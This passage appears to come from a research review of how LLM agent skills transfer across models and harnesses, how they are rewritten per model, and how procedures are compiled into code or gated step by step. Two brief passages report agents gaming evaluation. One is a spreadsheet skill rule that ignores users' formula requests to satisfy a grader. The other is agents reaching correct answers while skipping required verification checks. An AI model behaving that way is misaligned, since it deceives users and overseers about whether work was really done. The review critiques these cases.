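Existing studies can't confirm the expectation that a skill loses more of its value the more the target model differs from the source. On spreadsheets, the GPT-5.4 skill gave GPT-5.4 mini a much larger share of the possible gain than it gave the smaller nano, but in mathematics nano got the larger share. Two tasks and one family of models are too few to establish a trend. Studies that move skills between different companies' models don't help much either, because no study defines how different two models are or varies that difference while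 holding the skill's quality constant.

A change of harness can matter as much as a change of model. Yang and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 and moved skills between Codex and Claude Code:

| Task | Moved from | Moved to | No skill | Moved skill | Skill tuned in the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Codex | Claude Code | 22.1% | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| Spreadsheets | Claude Code | Codex | 27.5% | 71.1% | 85.0% |
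| Mathematics | Codex | Claude Code | 40.8% | 42.4% | 56.5% |
| Mathematics | Claude Code | Codex | 35.2% | 48.0% | 78.4% |

The spreadsheet skills kept most or all of their value, but the mathematics skill from Codex provided only about a tenth of the gain of a skill tuned in Claude Code. Both kinds of transfer therefore depend heavily on the task. If a skill fails after a company changes its model and harness together, as happened with the four weaker models in OpenSkill, the company can't tell from the score alone which change caused the failure.

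### Higher scores and compliance

Nearly all these experiments score the finished task, and none reports how many of a skill's steps the target model carried out. So, as in SkillsBench, a higher score doesn't show that the model followed the skill. A transferred skill can also raise the score by causing the model to disregard an instruction. The SkillOpt spreadsheet skill includes a rule to write fixed values even when the user's request mentions formulas such as XLOOKUP. This works for a grader that reads values, but a user who wanted a working formula would get a number that never updates. Any model that follows the skill will do the same, and the result will count as a successful transfer on the benchmark.

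Most of the experiments also put the skill's text directly in the prompt. This tests the quality of the instructions separately from a model's ability to find them. However, a skill that transfers well in these experiments could still have little effect on a model that rarely opens skills.

All of the seven studies except the benchmarks *SkillCraft* and AFTER also introduce a method for making skills and present transfer as one of its strengths. The few cases in which one team tested another's method suggest that a team's stake in its own method affects the results. The SkillOpt paper reports a score of 95.5% for GPT-5.5 with its household skill, while *SkillAdam* reports 87.3% from its own run of SkillOpt. None of the transfers in the SkillOpt paper fell below the no-skill score, but one of the six in *SkillAdam*'s test did.

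## Rewriting a skill for a particular model

The transfer experiments moved skills between models unchanged. Other researchers rewrite a skill for the model that will use it, and they generally report that the new version works better than the original. This could mean that each model needs its own wording, in which case a company has to maintain a version of each skill for every model it uses. But the rewriting may mostly fix general faults, in which case the new version would help other models too, and the company could share it across them.

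### One skill at three levels of detail

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, tried to vary how a skill is written without changing what it teaches. They wrote concise, moderate and detailed versions of a skill library for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In the concise version, the rule for finding an object is a one-sentence instruction to search every surface and container once before going back to any of them. The moderate version adds when to apply the rule. The detailed version has six numbered steps, the exact commands to type and an example search for a mug.

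They tested four Qwen3 models that share a design and differ mainly in size, from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then three Gemma 3 models from Google. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Model | No skill | Concise | Moderate | Detailed | Detailed minus concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 16.4 | 20.0 | 12.8 | −3.6 |
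| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 17.1 | −10.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 | −12.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 | −0.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 44.3 | 7.9 |

The best level of detail in a skill differs between models and does not increase steadily with model size. Qwen3-4B did best with the moderate version, the two largest Qwen3 models did best with the detailed version, and Qwen3-8B did best with no skill at all. Yu and colleagues read Qwen3-8B's traces and found that it often solved a task in a few direct commands without a skill, while the skills led it to explore and deliberate more than it needed to.

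The paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error, but the sample sizes can be inferred from the percentages for each type of task. For the Qwen3 models, the scores without a skill and with the moderate version fit 140 tasks, while the scores for the other two versions fit 280 runs on a slightly different mix of tasks. With samples this small, the margin of error for a difference between two scores is roughly plus or minus 7 to 11 points, which is larger than many of the differences in the table. Qwen3-4B scored best with the moderate version, but that could be chance. It is also uncertain whether Qwen3-8B does best without a skill, because only the detailed version clearly lowered its score.

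The comparison between the concise and detailed versions is more reliable, since both used the same mix of tasks. The extra detail lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11 points and raised Qwen3-14B's by 11, and a contrast that large is very unlikely to be chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that no simple rule predicts the best level of detail, but a rough one fits their results. In both families, more detail lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the larger ones, though it had almost no effect on Gemma3-12B.

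The three versions also differ in content as well as wording. Unlike the concise version, the detailed one contains commands and warnings about common mistakes, so a model that did better with it may have benefited from the extra information rather than the style.

### Searching for better wording

Yu and colleagues built a system called MASA (Model-Aware Skill Alignment) to find the right version of a skill for each model. It starts from a model card, a short profile of the target model's size, design and training, along with the strengths listed in its release notes. The card also includes weaknesses that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified in a few trial runs. For Qwen3-4B, the weaknesses are limited reasoning depth and possible trouble with complex planning.

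DeepSeek-V4-Pro then rewrites the skills in two stages:

- The first stage covers general skills, such as checking that a command worked. The target model attempts tasks with the current version, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro analyses the failures and writes a new version with the model card in view. MASA keeps the new version only if it scores higher, and tries up to ten times.
- The second stage covers skills for one type of task, such as heating food. Several different strategies might work here, so MASA keeps a tree of versions in which each is a rewrite of an earlier one. It can return to an older version if a newer one leads nowhere.

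Each attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for steps that change nothing. To choose which version in the tree to rewrite next, MASA gives each one a priority:

priority = average reward + 1.4 × √(ln(visits to its parent) / visits to this version)

The first term favours versions that have done well. The second is largest for versions MASA has rarely tried, which stops the search from settling on one version too early.

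The table compares the result with the shared moderate skills and with a single rewrite by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also had the model card. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and its scores are consistent with a test of 500 tasks.

| Model | ALFWorld: no skill | ALFWorld: shared skill | ALFWorld: single rewrite | ALFWorld: MASA | WebShop: best of the other three | WebShop: MASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
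| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 31.4% | 23.0% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 25.0% | 27.1% | 57.9% | 6.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 42.1% | 44.3% | 64.3% | 2.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 65.7% | 7.2% | 34.6% |

For the three larger models, MASA beat the best alternative by 20 to 27 points, far more than sampling error could explain. Its lead for Qwen3-4B was within the margin of error. On questions that require web searches, the average gain was only about one point. Yu and colleagues highlight a rise from 12.9% to 61.3% on one set of these questions, but even the other methods' scores on that set jump between roughly 10% and 65%. This variation looks more like a scoring fault than an effect of the skills.

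It is less clear how much of the large gains comes from fitting the skill to the model. The single rewrite used the same card and the same writer, and it improved on the shared skills by only 2 to 7 points in ALFWorld. Most of the benefit therefore came from the search, which tests many versions and keeps the best. Such a search could turn a poor skill into a good one even with a blank card. Yu and colleagues did not run the search without a card. They removed the card only from a small rewriting model trained on the search's results, and that model did worse without it.

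The larger models did badly on WebShop mainly because they wrote long reasoning before their commands and ran out of steps. Qwen3-14B wrote such reasoning in 97% of its steps, while Qwen3-4B never did. A shared skill could still include an instruction to write only the command, because it probably wouldn't hurt Qwen3-4B's performance.

The rules for choosing a product's colour are the best sign that the skills were really tailored to the models, because no single skill could contain all of them. When the shop doesn't offer the exact colour, the skills for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B tell the agent to go back and look for another product. Qwen3-8B, which tended to abandon products too easily, got a rule to buy the closest match. Qwen3-32B, which had trouble with coded names such as "d01green", got a procedure for matching part of the name.

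But two searches on the same model might also have produced contradictory rules, and nobody has tested this. The rule for Qwen3-8B also depends on the benchmark giving partial credit for an item in the wrong colour, which it does for every model. A customer who asked for a particular colour might prefer that the agent buy nothing.

### Writing in the steps that weak models skip

In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a skill can work for a strong model but fail for a weak one because its author left steps unstated, which the strong model takes anyway and the weak one omits. Their remedy is to find the missing steps and write them into the skill.

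The method first has both models attempt the same 20 training tasks with the original skill, and keeps those that the strong model solves. A language model then condenses each pair of traces into two lists of steps. Every step has one of six roles (set-up, execution, validation, recovery, output or other) and a more specific label, such as "workbook recalculation check". Labelling both runs together makes the same action more likely to get the same label.

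Next, the method lines the two lists up without changing their order and adds up the cost of the differences. A matched pair of steps costs:

- 0 if the role and the label are both the same
- 0.5 if only the role is the same
- 0.75 if only the label is the same
- 1 if both differ

Each step without a partner adds a penalty of 1. The distance between two runs is the lowest total penalty of any alignment, divided by the total number of steps in both lists. Identical runs have a distance of 0. Two runs of equal length with nothing in common have a distance of 0.5, because pairing two unlike steps adds a penalty of 1, whereas leaving both unpaired adds 2.

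In one spreadsheet task, GPT-4.1 mini took five steps. It opened the skill, read the request, rebuilt a sheet, recalculated the workbook and saved it. The recalculation reported no errors, but this meant little because the workbook contained no formulas. Suppose a strong model takes six steps on the same task, inspecting the workbook where GPT-4.1 mini only reread the request, and reopening the file to check the edited cells before it finishes. The cheapest alignment is:

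| Strong model (supposed) | GPT-4.1 mini | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up: open the skill | Set-up: open the skill | 0 |
| Set-up: inspect the workbook | Set-up: read the request | 0.5 |
| Execution: rebuild the sheet | Execution: rebuild the sheet | 0 |
| Validation: recalculate | Validation: recalculate | 0 |
| Validation: check the edited cells | No matching step | 1 |
| Output: save the workbook | Output: save the workbook | 0 |

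The total is 1.5 and the lists have 11 steps combined, so the distance is 1.5 / 11, or about 0.14. In Lan and colleagues' example, both runs have five steps and the lowest total for any alignment is 4.0, so the distance is 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40. Leaving two steps in each run unmatched would give the same total.

The number measures only how far apart the runs are. To decide what to change, a second language model compares the steps and looks for ones the weak model left out, did less thoroughly or took in the wrong order. It also looks for extra steps that failed and skills the weak model should have opened. It groups problems that recur across tasks, and a third model edits the skill to address them. The weak model then tries again with the new version. After up to six rounds of edits, the method keeps the version with the highest pass rate on 30 separate validation tasks.

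If an edit doesn't work, the next one has to take a different approach. In the spreadsheet skill, an early edit got GPT-4.1 mini to recalculate after making changes, but the model often stopped without looking at the cells. In one case, it only confirmed that the output file existed. The next edit required the model to reopen the saved file twice, once to check the formulas and once the values, and to keep working if either was wrong.

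### What the added steps achieved

Lan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the strong model for the two small GPT models in the table, and Qwen3.5-122B for the two small Qwen models. The original skills were public and included Anthropic's spreadsheet skill. The last two columns are for EvoSkill, which edits a skill using only the weak model's failures, and Skill Transfer.

| Test | Weak model | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Skill Transfer |
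|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (200 tasks) | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 36.5% | 48.5% |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| Spreadsheets | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| Treasury reports (70 tasks) | GPT-4.1 mini | 17.1% | 8.6% | 14.3% | 18.6% |
| Treasury reports | GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| Data analysis (150 tasks) | GPT-4.1 mini | 74.7% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
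| Data analysis | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Data analysis | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The original skill lowered the weak model's score in six of the eight rows, although the same skills had helped both strong models wherever Lan and colleagues tested them. Taken individually, only Qwen3.5-2B's loss is clearly larger than sampling error. Skill Transfer scored 4.7 to 23 points higher than the original skill in every row, and matched or beat EvoSkill.

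The gains are smaller when compared with using no skill. GPT-4.1 mini gained 33 points on spreadsheets, but the other seven gains range from 1.5 to 8.7 points and are mostly within sampling error. In those seven cases, much of the method's benefit came from undoing the harm done by the original skill. A company with a weak model and a skill that doesn't suit it could get part of this benefit by removing the skill.

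The distances between runs give mixed support to the explanation about missing steps. Skill Transfer brought the weak model closer to the strong one than the other methods did in seven of the eight rows. However, the original spreadsheet skill had already halved GPT-5.4 mini's distance from GPT-5.4, from 0.227 to 0.111, while its pass rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. Taking the right kinds of steps evidently isn't enough if the model carries them out badly, and Lan and colleagues accept that new instructions can do little for a model that lacks the necessary ability.

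The rewritten spreadsheet skill for GPT-5.4 mini suggests what was wrong with the original. The rule to always use formulas now depends on what the user asks for. New instructions require the agent to work out the exact range of cells before editing and to check the saved file before delivering it. Some additions are very narrow, such as advice on averaging the latest few entries in a row that has gaps. The skills still helped on a different set of 250 questions about tables, so the changes did more than fit the training tasks. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 44.4% to 69.2%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 75.6% to 77.6%.

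### Matching a skill to a measured profile

MASA and Skill Transfer both need the target model to attempt tasks from the skill's field. In *SkVM*, Chen and colleagues instead measure a model's basic abilities once and use the results to adapt any skill. They call this adaptation compilation because they treat a skill as a program and the model as the processor that runs it.

They identified 26 basic capabilities by analysing 50 representative skills, then checking and extending the list against their full collection of 15,063 popular skills. Each capability has levels of difficulty:

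| Capability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a procedure | Three steps in order | Five to seven steps with branches | Loops and checks |
| Running commands | One command | Commands with options and relative file paths | Several commands in a chain |
| Arithmetic | One operation | Several operations | Compound calculations |

Small tests for each level produce a profile of one model in one harness. Profiling took 7 minutes for Devstral Small and 31 minutes for Qwen3-30B, and cost less than 10 cents for each. SkVM then works out which levels a skill requires and compares them with the profile. If the model falls slightly short, SkVM makes the instructions easier to follow. For example, one model could not handle relative file paths, which depend on the folder the agent works in, so SkVM replaced them with full paths. If the gap is too large, SkVM switches to another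 method, such as a database query instead of a Python library. It can also revise the skill after failed runs.

Adapting a skill to a particular model may require replacing the method it recommends. One skill for creating slides recommends PptxGenJS, a library that an agent uses by writing JavaScript code. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with this skill. Devstral Small, running in OpenCode, mistook the library for a command-line program and kept issuing commands that could not work. Without the skill, it chose a Python library and scored 95. The instructions are clear to a model that recognises PptxGenJS, but they led a weaker model away from a method it could already use.

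Across eight models and three harnesses, the original skills lowered scores on 15% of tasks, ranging from 7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 25% for Qwen3-30B. SkVM's versions lowered scores on 4.5% of tasks and had the highest average score for every model in every harness. Weaker models gained the most. For Qwen3-30B, the original skill was worse than no skill in 11 of 14 task categories. SkVM's first version, before any revisions in response to failed runs, raised that model's average score by 88%.

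Chen and colleagues also partly tested whether general rewriting would work as well, by having Claude Opus 4.6 improve the skills with Anthropic's Skill Creator, a tool for writing and revising skills. In a minimal harness, SkVM's versions scored 25% higher than Skill Creator's for Qwen3-30B and 10% higher for Devstral Small, and the advantage was larger for weaker models. This is evidence for tailoring, but SkVM also learned from failed runs, so the profile may not explain the whole difference. Strong models can also use full file paths at least as easily as relative ones. Chen and colleagues did not test a skill compiled for one model on another.

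### Changing only the format

In *SKCC*, Ouyang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that even a skill's layout should depend on the agent running it. Their compiler puts instructions inside labelled tags for Claude Code, for example, and keeps ordinary formatted text for Kimi CLI. With the compiled skills, the pass rate on SkillsBench tasks rose from 21.1% to 33.3% in Claude Code, from 35.1% to 48.7% in Kimi CLI and from 38.5% to 42.3% in Codex, but changed little in Gemini CLI.

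Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the format suits only one model by giving the Kimi version to three models. Kimi K2.5 improved, while GLM-5.1 went from 43 to 44 successes out of 88 and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 64 to 65. The researchers conclude that each model needs its own format. However, their detailed results list Kimi as running in Kimi CLI and the other two in OpenHands, so the harness could explain the difference.

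The compiler also adds safety rules, such as a time limit on web requests, to about 95% of skills, which makes it hard to attribute the gains to the format. Kimi's gain is especially hard to attribute to format because its version uses the same kind of formatted text as the original.

### When the strong model benefits too

If a rewritten skill helps because it suits one model, it should do less for others. Lan and colleagues gave their rewritten spreadsheet skills to GPT-5.4, the strong model that had done well with the original:

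| Skill rewritten for | Weak model: original skill | Weak model: rewritten skill | GPT-5.4: original skill | GPT-5.4: rewritten skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25.5% | 48.5% | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 51.5% | 67.5% | 81.3% |

GPT-5.4 improved with both skills. It gained 13.8 points with the second, more than the 12 points gained by the model for which Lan and colleagues had rewritten that skill. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini was 28 points with the original skill and about 30 with the new one. The exact figures are slightly uncertain because one pass over 200 tasks can't produce a score of 81.3%, so the test with that score must have differed from the others in some way.

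Lan and colleagues explain that a strong model usually takes the steps that a skill leaves unstated, but not always, so writing them down makes it more reliable. This seems right, so a weak model is useful for finding faults in a skill that affect every model. A developer who rewrites a skill for a cheaper model should try the new version on the expensive one before deciding to maintain both versions.

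Other studies also find that improvements carry over to other models. Skills that *SkillBoost* (2026) tuned on Claude Opus 4.6 beat human-written skills on two other models across all four benchmarks. In the transfer experiments, GPT-5.4 mini did about as well on average with skills tuned on GPT-5.5 as with skills tuned on itself. *SKILLADAM* suggests that such skills capture how to do the task rather than wording that suits the model they were tuned on.

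Tailoring a skill to a model could still help. GPT-4.1 mini gained 23 points from its rewritten skill and GPT-5.4 gained 9, though GPT-5.4 had less room to improve. The PptxGenJS case and the opposite effects of detail on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B also suggest that the same text isn't best for every model.

### Running every rewritten skill on every model

To separate tailoring from general improvement, researchers would have to run every rewritten skill on every model. With two models, A and B, the value of tailoring is the average advantage of a model's own skill over the other's:

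tailoring = [(A with A's skill − A with B's skill) + (B with B's skill − B with A's skill)] / 2

If both models score 6 points higher with B's skill than with A's, the first bracket is −6 and the second is 6, so tailoring is zero. If each model instead scores 6 points higher with its own skill, both brackets are 6, and so is tailoring.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this one in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*. Their method builds skills from a model's successful and failed runs. They swapped the finished skills between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tested them on six benchmarks. The models scored higher with the borrowed skills than with no skill in 11 of 12 cases, and each model's score rose by 4.2 points on average.

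The models did better with their own skills than with each other's. In Claude Code, their own skills raised GLM-5.2's score by an average of 7.6 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 9.5. In Codex, the gains were 6.0 and 6.3 points. Tailoring is worth about 4.4 points if the swap was run in Claude Code, or 1.9 if it was run in Codex. Between half and two thirds of the benefit therefore came from general improvement, and the rest from tailoring. This is the best available estimate, but it comes from one pair of models and one method.

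A larger experiment would need several independent rewrites for each model, because even two rewrites for the same model will differ by chance. All runs should use the same harness, and tasks that were not used in the rewriting. The experiment should also include a skill built from several models' runs, since Belikova and colleagues found that such skills did better than those from any single model. If the combined skill matched each model's own version, there would be little reason to maintain separate ones. Ma and colleagues have already made 120 comparisons with borrowed skills, but they tested the models' own skills on different sets of tasks.

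*SIGIL* (2026) compiles a skill into a program that several models can share, which might reduce the need for tailored wording, but the same experiment would still be useful for skills that remain in prose. Yu and colleagues could run it with files they already have. Their four tailored skill libraries and four models make 16 combinations, and they have reported only the 4 that pair a model with its own library. Testing the other 12 on the 140 household tasks would take 1,680 runs, fewer than the 6,000 that the second stage of MASA's search can use for a single model.

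## Putting the procedure into program code

However well a skill is worded, the model decides which step comes next and may skip one. The alternative is to put the order of the steps in ordinary program code and call the model only for steps that need judgement. In the refund example, the program would run the identity check and could call the payment function only after the check succeeded. The model would interpret the customer's message and write the reply. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that this is the only way to guarantee that a rule is followed, because telling a model the rule only makes it more likely to comply. If that is right, the same program could work with every model.

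Such a program blocks forbidden calls and also takes the next step itself. In the trial by Elkoussy and Perez, blocking alone raised compliance for five of seven models, but the model still had to work out what to do instead.

### From a skill's text to a program

*SIGIL* presents a compiler from the University of Michigan that builds such a program from an ordinary skill. One of its examples is a public skill for complying with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In this example, a developer wants to add AI-generated summaries of patient visits to a product, which means sending patient data to an outside company. The skill requires a business associate agreement, a contract on handling such data, before the developer sends any protected health information. It also forbids logging this information and calls for a specialist review if the summaries will influence clinical decisions.

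Deciding whether a text contains protected health information takes judgement. Checking for the agreement before sending anything does not. SIGIL separates the two kinds of work in four stages:

- A language model reads the skill and lists its requirements. For each one it records the source passage, the conditions, and whether the action is required, optional or forbidden. A model acting as critic compares the list with the skill and sends back anything missing.
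- The model then expresses the requirements in an intermediate form, a graph built from 13 types of instruction. The graph shows which step follows which and what data passes between them.
- SIGIL validates the graph. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether every step receives the data it needs and every action has a working tool attached. Others need a model's judgement, such as whether the graph really enforces a requirement. If errors remain after a limited number of repairs, compilation fails.
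- Fixed rules turn the graph into code in Jac, a programming language that can include calls to a model. No model takes part in this stage.

For the visit summaries, the central part of the program looks like this:

| Instruction | What happens | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT | Classify the input as protected health information or not | The model |
| OBSERVE | Look up the agreement's status in a registry | The registry |
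| BRANCH | Continue only if the agreement is valid | The program |
| ACT | Send the data to the outside company | The program |
| RETURN | Otherwise stop and report that the request is blocked | The program |

In the branch for health information, every path to the sending step goes through the lookup, so a model can't skip the lookup and send the data too early. The program implements the rule about logs by restricting where the data can go. It also sets when the specialist review happens, but lets the reviewing agent decide how to do it.

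### Adherence on eleven skills

The researchers tested SIGIL on 11 public skills for legal compliance, scientific validation and clinical work, where following the procedure is part of getting the task right. They wrote three tasks per skill and ran each task three times, for 99 runs per model. GPT-5 drafted a list of each skill's requirements independently of the compiler, and experts corrected it. GPT-5 then judged what share of the applicable requirements each run met.

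When the models read the skill themselves, they met between 26% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 54% of the requirements on average. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four runtime models (Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B) scored 100%. Programs compiled by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.4% to 100%. Claude Opus 5 improved greatly with a program it had compiled itself, so the benefit does not come only from a strong model helping weaker ones.

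Rewriting the skills achieved much less. On GPT-4o, adherence was 32.6% with the original skills and 31.7% with SkVM's adapted versions. GEPA, which revises instructions using feedback from earlier runs, reached 37.2% after 45 trials that directly optimized adherence. The comparison is not quite even, because SkVM used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the skills and GEPA used GPT-5, while SIGIL used Claude Opus 5. A stronger model might have helped the other two methods, but probably not by 60 percentage points.

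Each model call also became four to six times smaller, because the program supplies only what the current step needs. Excluding compilation, three of the models used 21% to 45% fewer tokens in total. Llama-3.1-8B used 2.13 times as many, mainly because it had previously stopped before finishing the procedure.

On SkillsBench, the same programs raised the average share of checks passed by 35.7 points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 20.8 for Claude Opus 5, but by only 3.5 for GLM-5.2. The programs' value depended on how each model used them, since the agent had to choose a program and supply its inputs. GPT-4o and GLM-5.2 sometimes called a program piece by piece instead of handing over the whole procedure.

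### What the 100% includes

Code enforces most, but not all, of the requirements behind the perfect score. In the programs from Claude Opus 5, 83.7% of the mandatory requirements were part of the program's structure. The other 16.3% remained as instructions to the runtime model, which could have failed to follow them. In the programs from GPT-5.6 Sol, 72.3% were part of the structure and 2.5% were missing altogether.

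The 83.7% includes steps where the program guarantees only that it will query the model, not that the answer will be correct. For example, a visit summary might name no patient but mention a rare illness and a small village. If the model decides that this is not protected health information, the program skips the agreement lookup and may send the summary out. The patient's privacy then depends on one classification by the model, even though the program runs its steps in the prescribed order.

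The scoring rules count a wrong decision of this kind as a failure, so a score of 100% means that GPT-5 accepted every relevant decision, including those by Llama-3.1-8B. That is surprising for such a small, old model. The tasks may have needed only easy judgements, or GPT-5 may have been lenient. It could see the compiled program as well as the trace, and a clear safeguard in the code might have made it less critical of what the model did. The researchers told it not to give automatic credit for structure, but they report no human check of its verdicts. The gap between 54% and 100% is so large that leniency is unlikely to explain all of it, but the exact figure of 100% is less certain.

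The guarantee also covers only actions taken through the program. If the surrounding agent has another tool that can send data, it can bypass the compiled procedure.

### Errors in compilation

If a compiler misreads a skill, the mistake goes into every run on every model, whereas a model that misreads a skill may do so in one run and not in the next. If SIGIL recorded the agreement as optional, all four models would send data without it. The validator might not detect the error, because it compares the program with requirements that a model extracted from the same text. But a person can inspect the program before anyone uses it and correct the mistake once. Jiang and colleagues also identify a security risk, which is that an attacker who can change the workflow's rules defeats the enforcement.

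*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often compilation goes wrong when the compiler has never seen the task done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compiled skills into programs for 84 SkillsBench tasks, using only the skill and the request. On 32 tasks, a program failed visibly and the agent went back to the skill. On another 10, a program returned a wrong answer without any error. These silent errors are more dangerous because nothing prompts the agent to recover, and 9 of the 10 runs scored zero. Scores across all the tasks were still about the same as with the original skills, so the compiled programs also helped on some tasks.

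The researchers' remedy, SkillCache, first has an agent complete the task with the ordinary skill. A compiler then turns the record of that run into programs, leaving the judgements to the model. It replays the result in a fresh copy of the environment before accepting it. If a program fails later, the model takes over that one step. Replay can't catch every error because it uses the original request. Three programs had a value from that request written into their code, and they gave wrong answers when the researchers changed the value in the request.

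### One program on several models

Ni and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 programs based on Claude Opus 4.8's runs. Average scores rose by 16 to 25 points, to near Opus 4.8's own 69%, and token use fell by 72% to 81%. These results make the method look better than it is, because each program came from Opus 4.8's run on the same request the other model was then given, and could include part of Opus 4.8's solution.

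The tests with changed requests are more convincing. The researchers altered the data, file names or wording in 24 of the tasks to make 66 new requests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 54% on these with the skills alone and 92% with the programs. Both Claude models had already solved all 24 tasks, so the programs started from a method that worked.

How strong does the software's control have to be before the choice of model stops mattering? Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated purchasing projects. A user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps again. The agent must carry out each step once, and only when the steps it depends on are complete. The researchers varied what the agent received: only the conversation, an accurate checklist, a direct instruction on each turn, or the same instruction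 plus a gate that refuses any step that is not allowed. The table gives the share of 15-step projects completed without a single error:

| Support | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 32% | 50% | 63% |
| Checklist | 36% | 59% | 88% |
| Instruction each turn | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| Instruction and gate | 97% | 98% | 93% |

Without the gate, success depends heavily on the model, but with it the three columns are nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a simple program that attempts every request would also succeed 99% of the time behind the gate. The models therefore look alike because the hard part was keeping track of the project, which the software handled. When a model rephrased the user's requests, the software sometimes matched them to the wrong step, and success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%.

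A safeguard also helps only if the model makes the mistake it prevents. On airline tasks from tau²-bench, a gate based on the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted a forbidden change. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), in which strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones, similarly found that scaffolds help less as the target model improves and can disrupt what a strong model already does correctly.

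### Releasing one step at a time

A company can also control the order of steps without compiling anything. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) kept the procedure as text but had a server release one step at a time. The agent carries out the step, reports what it did, and only then receives the next one. The agent can't reorder steps, skip ahead or check the current step against the rest of the procedure, but the company knows the prescribed path in advance and gets a record of each step.

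They compared this with putting the whole procedure in the system prompt, in 15,475 runs on industrial procedures from SOP-Bench. Both groups had the same text, which the researchers had rewritten with exact tool names, decision thresholds, and words such as MUST and MAY. They used three measures:

- A run is adherent if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. The order of the calls doesn't matter.
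- Path consistency is the share of adherent runs that used the most common sequence of tool calls.
- Grounded success is the share of all runs that were both correct and adherent. Raw success counts every correct answer.

| Model | Adherent: whole text | Adherent: by step | Path consistency: whole text | Path consistency: by step | Grounded success: whole text | Grounded success: by step | Change in raw success, in points |
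|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 53% | 58% | 61.0% | 67.5% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 65% | 78% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 70% | 77% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 74% | 79% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 |

Step-by-step delivery raised grounded success by 6.5 points for Ministral, the small model, but the larger models gained nothing and lost some raw success. Ministral could carry out individual steps but often failed to reconstruct the procedure from a long text. Its gap to Kimi K2.5 shrank from about 24 points to 16. Runs became two to three times as expensive, but a Ministral run still cost about a cent, half as much as a Kimi run with the whole text.

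Only DeepSeek's and GLM's gains in path consistency are clearly larger than chance would explain. Ministral used more distinct sequences than before, because the server fixes the order of the instructions but not every tool call the agent makes within a step.

### Correct answers that bypass the procedure

The gap between raw and grounded success is small on average, at 2 to 5 points with the whole text, but very large in one domain. In the know-your-business tasks, an agent has to run verification checks on a company. With the whole text, DeepSeek answered 73 of 90 correctly (81%), but in 36 of those runs it called fewer than half of the expected tools, which left 37 grounded successes. With one step at a time, it answered only 35 correctly (39%), all in adherent runs, so the number of grounded successes barely changed. A bank that looked only at raw success with the whole text would have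 overestimated how reliably the agent ran the checks.

Schabert and Peters describe the bypassing runs as ones in which the agent used none of the prescribed tools, but their measure would also count an agent that called 4 tools out of 10 as bypassing. An agent that calls only half of the tools, and in the wrong order, still passes. If a run must include every expected tool, step-by-step delivery lowers adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. The researchers caution that this stricter measure is also unreliable, because the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task needs. The improvement is therefore well supported for Ministral but uncertain for the stronger models.

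The server also accepts the agent's report that a step is finished without checking it. *StateGate* (2026) makes the general point that a permitted move to the next step doesn't prove that the agent completed the last one. SIGIL's programs are stricter about this where they call a tool directly.

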